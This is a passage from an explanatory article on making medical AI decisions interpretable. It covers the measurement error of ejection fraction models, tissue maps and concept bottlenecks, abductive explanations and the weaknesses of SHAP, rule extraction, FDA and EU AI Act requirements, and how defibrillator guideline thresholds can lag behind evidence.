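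An error of 4 points is realistic. EchoNet-Dynamic, a model that Stanford researchers published in 2020, estimates the ejection fraction from ultrasound videos of the heart (echocardiograms). Its estimates differed from the experts' by an average of 4.1 points on Stanford's videos and 6.0 points on videos from another hospital system.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, an average error of 4 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5. The chance that an expert would read 35 per cent or less is then

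$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{35-36}{5}\right)=\Phi(-0.2)\approx0.42$$

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. The measurement therefore hardly settles which side of the threshold this patient is on. With the same error, a measured 45 per cent would leave a chance of only 2 per cent.

The 42 per cent is probably too high, because most people who have an echocardiogram are well above the threshold and the formula doesn't account for this. The error also varies between patients. EchoNet-Dynamic came within 5 points of the expert's figure for 72 per cent of heartbeats in ordinary videos, but only 51 per cent in videos with an irregular rhythm. A good display would use the error measured in similar patients.

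Repeating the measurement reduces the uncertainty but may not settle the decision. If four independent measurements averaged 36 per cent, the standard deviation would fall to 2.5 and the chance to 34 per cent. The threshold would still be inside the likely range when the doctor had to decide.

### A tracing that cardiologists can correct

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) tested a model of the same design on 3,495 echocardiograms. For each one, either the AI or a sonographer outlined the ventricle and gave an initial ejection fraction. One of ten cardiologists then reviewed the result without knowing whether the AI or a sonographer had produced it.

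| Result | AI first | Sonographer first |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed the value by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Cardiologist's change crossed the 35% threshold | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Average difference from an earlier cardiologist's reading | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |
| Cardiologist's median time | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |

Cardiologists may anchor on the first value they see, so fewer corrections alone do not show that the AI was more accurate. The comparison with the earlier reading is better evidence, because the cardiologist who made that reading had seen neither the AI's value nor the new sonographer's. He et al. added the 35 per cent comparison after the trial, and they did not measure whether patients did better. Their results also show that the human standard is imprecise. If two cardiologists' readings differ by 6 or 7 points on average, neither can reliably distinguish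 34 from 36 per cent.

The cardiologists in this trial could check the outline and redraw it, which changed the ejection fraction. This is a considerable advantage over a heatmap, which a doctor can only accept or distrust. But an outline explains the ejection fraction only if the software calculates it from the outline. In the original EchoNet-Dynamic, a separate network estimated the ejection fraction directly from the video and the outlines served mainly to find each heartbeat, so an accurate outline could appear beside a wrong ejection fraction.

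### A tissue map between the scan and the referral

De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, built a system in which the intermediate result does feed the decision. DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London developed it for optical coherence tomography, a three-dimensional scan of the retina. It has two stages:

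1. A segmentation network turns the scan into a tissue map, which labels each point as, for example, a normal layer of the retina, fluid or a scanning artefact. It learned from 877 scans that people had partly outlined by hand.
2. A classification network sees only the tissue map and recommends one of four levels of referral, from observation to urgent. It learned from 14,884 scans.

In a test on 997 patients, the system chose the wrong referral level for 5.5 per cent. The two best of eight experts, working from the scan alone, were wrong for 6.7 and 6.8 per cent.

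Separating the stages also made the system easier to adapt to a different scanner. On scans from another make of machine, the error rate was 46.6 per cent. The researchers retrained only the segmentation network with scans from that machine, and it fell to 3.4 per cent. The classification network needed no change because a tissue map means the same thing whichever machine took the scan.

An eye doctor who sees that the map omits a pocket of fluid has a specific reason to reject the referral. The map is also faithful in one respect, because it is the second network's only information about the patient. But it does not show how that network weighed the fluid against everything else, so a correct map can still lead to a wrong referral. Not all later systems use a map. RETFound (2023), which Moorfields researchers helped develop, learned from 1.6 million retinal images without one.

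### Concepts that carry hidden information

A concept bottleneck model applies the same idea to findings that a doctor can name. One network *g* estimates the concepts from the image, and another, *f*, makes the prediction from the concepts alone:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used this design to grade arthritis on knee radiographs, with concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. If the model reports a bone spur that isn't there, a doctor can correct the concept and get a new grade. The models were about as accurate as networks without a bottleneck, and correcting the concepts reduced their errors.

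Concepts are usually scores between 0 and 1, so they can leak information that their names don't describe. Suppose a bone spur gets a score of 0.91 at one hospital and 0.93 at another, where patients have worse arthritis. A doctor would read both scores as "spur present", but *f* can learn that 0.93 indicates a higher grade. The prediction would then depend on the hospital, which is not one of the concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated such leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. In one experiment, a model could partly predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from concept scores that should have contained no information about it.

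The risk of leakage is greatest when developers train both networks together, because training then rewards *g* for hiding useful information in its scores. De Fauw's team avoided this by training their segmentation network only on hand-drawn outlines. Developers can also pass only "present" or "absent" to *f*, though this discards legitimate uncertainty too. They can test for leakage by changing a score from 0.91 to 0.93 and checking whether the grade changes.

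### Facts that guarantee the decision

A clinician may also want to know which facts about the patient were enough for a recommendation. An abductive explanation answers this exactly. For a model *f* and a patient *x*, it is a set of inputs *S* such that

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every }x'\text{ with }x'_S=x_S$$

and no input can be removed from *S* without losing the guarantee. A deletion algorithm finds such a set by trying to remove each input in turn.

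A simplified version of the defibrillator rule recommends the device if a patient is likely to live for more than a year and has either an ejection fraction of 30 per cent or less, or one of 35 per cent or less with symptoms. One example patient has an ejection fraction of 28 per cent, symptoms and a long life expectancy.

1. Remove the ejection fraction. It could now be 60 per cent, which would change the recommendation, so put it back.
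2. Remove the symptoms. At 28 per cent the rule recommends the device with or without them, so leave them out.
3. Remove the life expectancy. It could now be six months, so put it back.

The explanation is "ejection fraction 28 per cent and life expectancy over a year". For a patient at 34 per cent, step 2 would fail and the explanation would include the symptoms. A doctor who is unsure whether breathlessness comes from the heart or the lungs would learn that the answer matters for the second patient but not for the first.

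A decision may have several explanations, and the order of deletion determines which one the algorithm finds. In the chest-pain tree described earlier, a patient with three "yes" answers goes to coronary care. If the algorithm removes the ECG change first, the explanation is chest pain and the other risk factor, but if it removes those two first, the explanation is the ECG change, which is the doctor's actual reason.

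Checking the guarantee for a trained network also takes a lot of computation, because the software must account for every combination of values the removed inputs could take. Some of these combinations occur in no patient, so an explanation may include facts that are unnecessary for real patients.

### Comparing a model's reasons with critical symptoms

Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, used abductive explanations to test whether models rely on critical symptoms, findings that are enough for a doctor to make a diagnosis. They trained three simple classifiers on public datasets, including one of 569 breast tumours and one of 303 patients examined for heart disease. For each patient with a critical combination of findings, an algorithm searched for an explanation that omitted the combination. If it found one, they counted the model as misaligned with clinical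 reasoning, even if the diagnosis was correct.

All the classifiers diagnosed the critical cases correctly, but on the breast data even the best met the standard in only about 14 per cent of them. On the heart data, the worst met it in about 86 per cent and the best in more than 94 per cent. Sonna and Grastien suggest, but did not test, that the heart models did better partly because their inputs used clinical cut-offs, whereas the breast measurements were split at the median.

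The chest-pain tree shows that their standard is too strict. The patient with three "yes" answers has an explanation that omits the ECG change, so the tree would fail the standard even though doctors use it as their rule. Sonna and Grastien recognise this and propose a looser standard that requires only one explanation to contain the critical combination.

The clinical conclusion is even weaker, because Sonna and Grastien found the critical symptoms by searching the training data for combinations that occurred only in positive cases, rather than having clinicians choose them. The labels for the breast data also appear to be reversed. Sonna and Grastien report 357 positive cases, which is the number of benign tumours in that dataset, and their critical combination includes a smooth outline, which usually suggests a benign tumour. The study therefore supports the claim that the audit can be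 run more strongly than the claim that these models reason differently from doctors.

### An irrelevant input with the highest SHAP value

Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that Shapley values can give an irrelevant input a larger score than a relevant one. They call an input irrelevant to a prediction if it appears in none of the prediction's abductive explanations. They prove the result by constructing yes/no classifiers, with arbitrarily many inputs, where this happens.

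A small invented example for eye referrals uses an urgency score from 0 to 4:

| Fluid in the central retina | Sudden loss of vision | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Yes | No | 3 |
| No | Yes | 4 |
| No | No | 0 |

For a patient with both findings, the fluid alone guarantees a score of 3. The loss of vision is irrelevant, because it guarantees nothing by itself and changes nothing once the fluid is known. If the four combinations are equally common, the average score is 2.5. Knowing about the fluid gives 3, and knowing about the loss of vision gives an average of 3.5, so

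$$\phi_{\text{fluid}}=\tfrac12(3-2.5)+\tfrac12(3-3.5)=0,\qquad \phi_{\text{vision}}=\tfrac12(3.5-2.5)+\tfrac12(3-3)=0.5$$

SHAP assigns all of the attribution to the irrelevant finding. Changing the baseline to a patient with neither finding doesn't help, because the fluid then gets an attribution of 1 and the loss of vision gets 2.

SHAP was arguably never meant to identify sufficient reasons. It averages over situations in which the fluid is unknown, where vision loss matters a lot. The proof shows that cases like this example exist, but not how often they occur in clinical models. Still, a doctor who reads the longest bar as the reason for the referral is using SHAP to answer the question that abductive explanations address, and in this example the answer is wrong.

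### Rules from a network's internal numbers

Developers can also try to extract readable rules from a complex network. Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, did this in four steps:

1. Train a transformer that condenses each patient's record into a short list of numbers.
2. Fit a decision tree to those numbers, which gives rules such as "if number 5 is above 0.44 and number 11 is at most −0.21, then diabetic".
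3. Select the rules that cover enough patients with enough confidence.
4. Use gradients and the network's attention weights to find the five measurements that most affect the numbers in a rule, then fit a tree with at most two levels of questions to those measurements.

The diabetes rule became "glucose above 127.5 mg/dL and body mass index above 29.8". The table shows results for four of the six datasets. The score is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

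| Dataset | Rule from the raw measurements | Rule from the network's numbers | Translated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.779 |
| CDC diabetes survey | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.758 |
| Cleveland heart disease | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.717 |
| Adrenoleukodystrophy, a nerve disease | 0.986 | 0.863 | 0.862 |

Translated rules beat rules from the raw measurements in five of the six datasets, so the method may be a good way to find simple rules. It is less convincing as an explanation of the network. A faithful translation should perform about as well as the original rule, but the heart rule lost most of its advantage and the diabetes rules became much better. The translated rule is in effect a new model, so doctors should judge it by its own accuracy.

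A learned threshold can also resemble a guideline threshold by coincidence. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues note that the learned glucose threshold of 127.5 is close to 126 mg/dL, the diagnostic limit for diabetes. But that limit applies to fasting glucose. The Pima dataset records glucose two hours after a sugary drink, and the limit for that test is 200 mg/dL.

Their heart rule predicts disease if the patient's maximum heart rate is above 149 and the ST segment falls by no more than 1.4 mm during exercise. Both findings usually suggest a healthy heart, so the rule looks reversed. A cardiologist could notice this immediately from the rule, as Caruana's team noticed the asthma term, but could hardly notice it from the network's own numbers.

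### What US and EU law require

The United States exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the developer intends professionals to be able to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software for a decision about an individual patient.

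A threshold display suits this condition because a doctor can compare 36 with 35 and look up the guideline. A list of SHAP values shows what moved the score but gives no medical basis for acting on it. However, the condition concerns what the developer intends. The experiments with biased models showed that clinicians can be shown evidence of a fault and still follow the advice.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. A program that measures the ejection fraction from an echocardiogram is therefore a device, however well its output is explained, and so is a multimodal model that reads a scan. A program that takes the ejection fraction from a cardiologist's report and checks it against the guideline might qualify.

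The FDA published its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January, replacing the 2022 version. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the agency now more explicitly allows exempt software to give a single recommendation. That makes the review condition more important, since the clinician may no longer see alternatives.

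The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output. Developers must also enable the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard the systems' advice. The Act does not prescribe SHAP, heatmaps or any other method. It also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. This right applies only to listed uses, which include emergency triage but not medical devices in general.

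These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Existing EU law on medical devices applies in the meantime.

### When the guideline is the problem

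An explanation tied to a threshold is only as good as the threshold, and guidelines can lag behind medical practice. In the early defibrillator trials, 10 to 15 per cent of patients without the device died suddenly each year. Better drugs have reduced this to about 3 per cent, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Optimizing the Primary Prevention of Sudden Cardiac Death* (2025). If a defibrillator prevented two thirds of sudden deaths, it would save about seven of every 100 patients a year at a risk of 10 per cent, but about two at 3 per cent. The benefit in the treatment threshold formula has shrunk while the harm of surgery remains, yet the guideline limit is still 35 per cent.

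Guidelines can also differ on the same evidence. The American guideline gives its strongest recommendation whether or not coronary artery disease caused the heart failure. The 2021 European guideline gave a weaker one for patients whose heart failure had another cause. The American College of Cardiology's *ICD Therapy for Primary Prevention in HFrEF* (2024) notes that the DANISH trial found no statistically significant reduction in deaths among those patients. Software that displayed only one guideline would not show the doctor this difference.

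The definition of "reduced" ejection fraction can change. In August 2026, the European Society of Cardiology (2026) redefined heart failure with reduced ejection fraction to include any ejection fraction below 50 per cent, and abolished the category for 41 to 49 per cent. A patient at 45 per cent was reclassified as having reduced ejection fraction without any change in the heart. A display should therefore name the guideline, its year and the action that the threshold is for.

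The patient at 36 per cent illustrates a more serious limitation, because most sudden cardiac deaths occur in people above the threshold. In the CMR GUIDE trial, 353 patients with an ejection fraction of 36 to 50 per cent and scarring on a heart MRI received either a defibrillator or a monitor. Sudden death or a dangerous rhythm occurred in 7.8 per cent of those with the defibrillator and 9.2 per cent of those with the monitor, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sudden deaths alone were less common with the defibrillator, at 1.7 against 5.8 per cent, and patients under 70 appeared to benefit. The European Society of Cardiology describes the overall result as neutral. The result does not justify a higher threshold for everyone, but a doctor might reasonably discuss it with a 50-year-old at 36 per cent who has a scarred heart, and would be less likely to do so if the display reported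 only "above threshold".

Patients with several diseases are the hardest to fit into a rule. Suppose two patients have an ejection fraction of 30 per cent, symptoms and a 3 per cent yearly risk of sudden death. The first has a 5 per cent yearly risk of dying from something else, while the second, who also has kidney failure and cancer, has a 27 per cent risk. If these risks stay constant, about 38 per cent of patients like the first will eventually die suddenly, compared with 10 per cent of patients like the second. Both can expect to live more than a year, so both qualify for the device, although the second has much less to gain.

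The American guideline describes the defibrillator as particularly good value when the risk of death from other causes is low, but it gives no number for that risk. According to a summary by Guideline Central (2026), the new European guideline advises doctors to consider assessing frailty. Software can prompt for both assessments and show them next to the ejection fraction, but it should not turn them into pass-or-fail tests, because no guideline sets a threshold for either.
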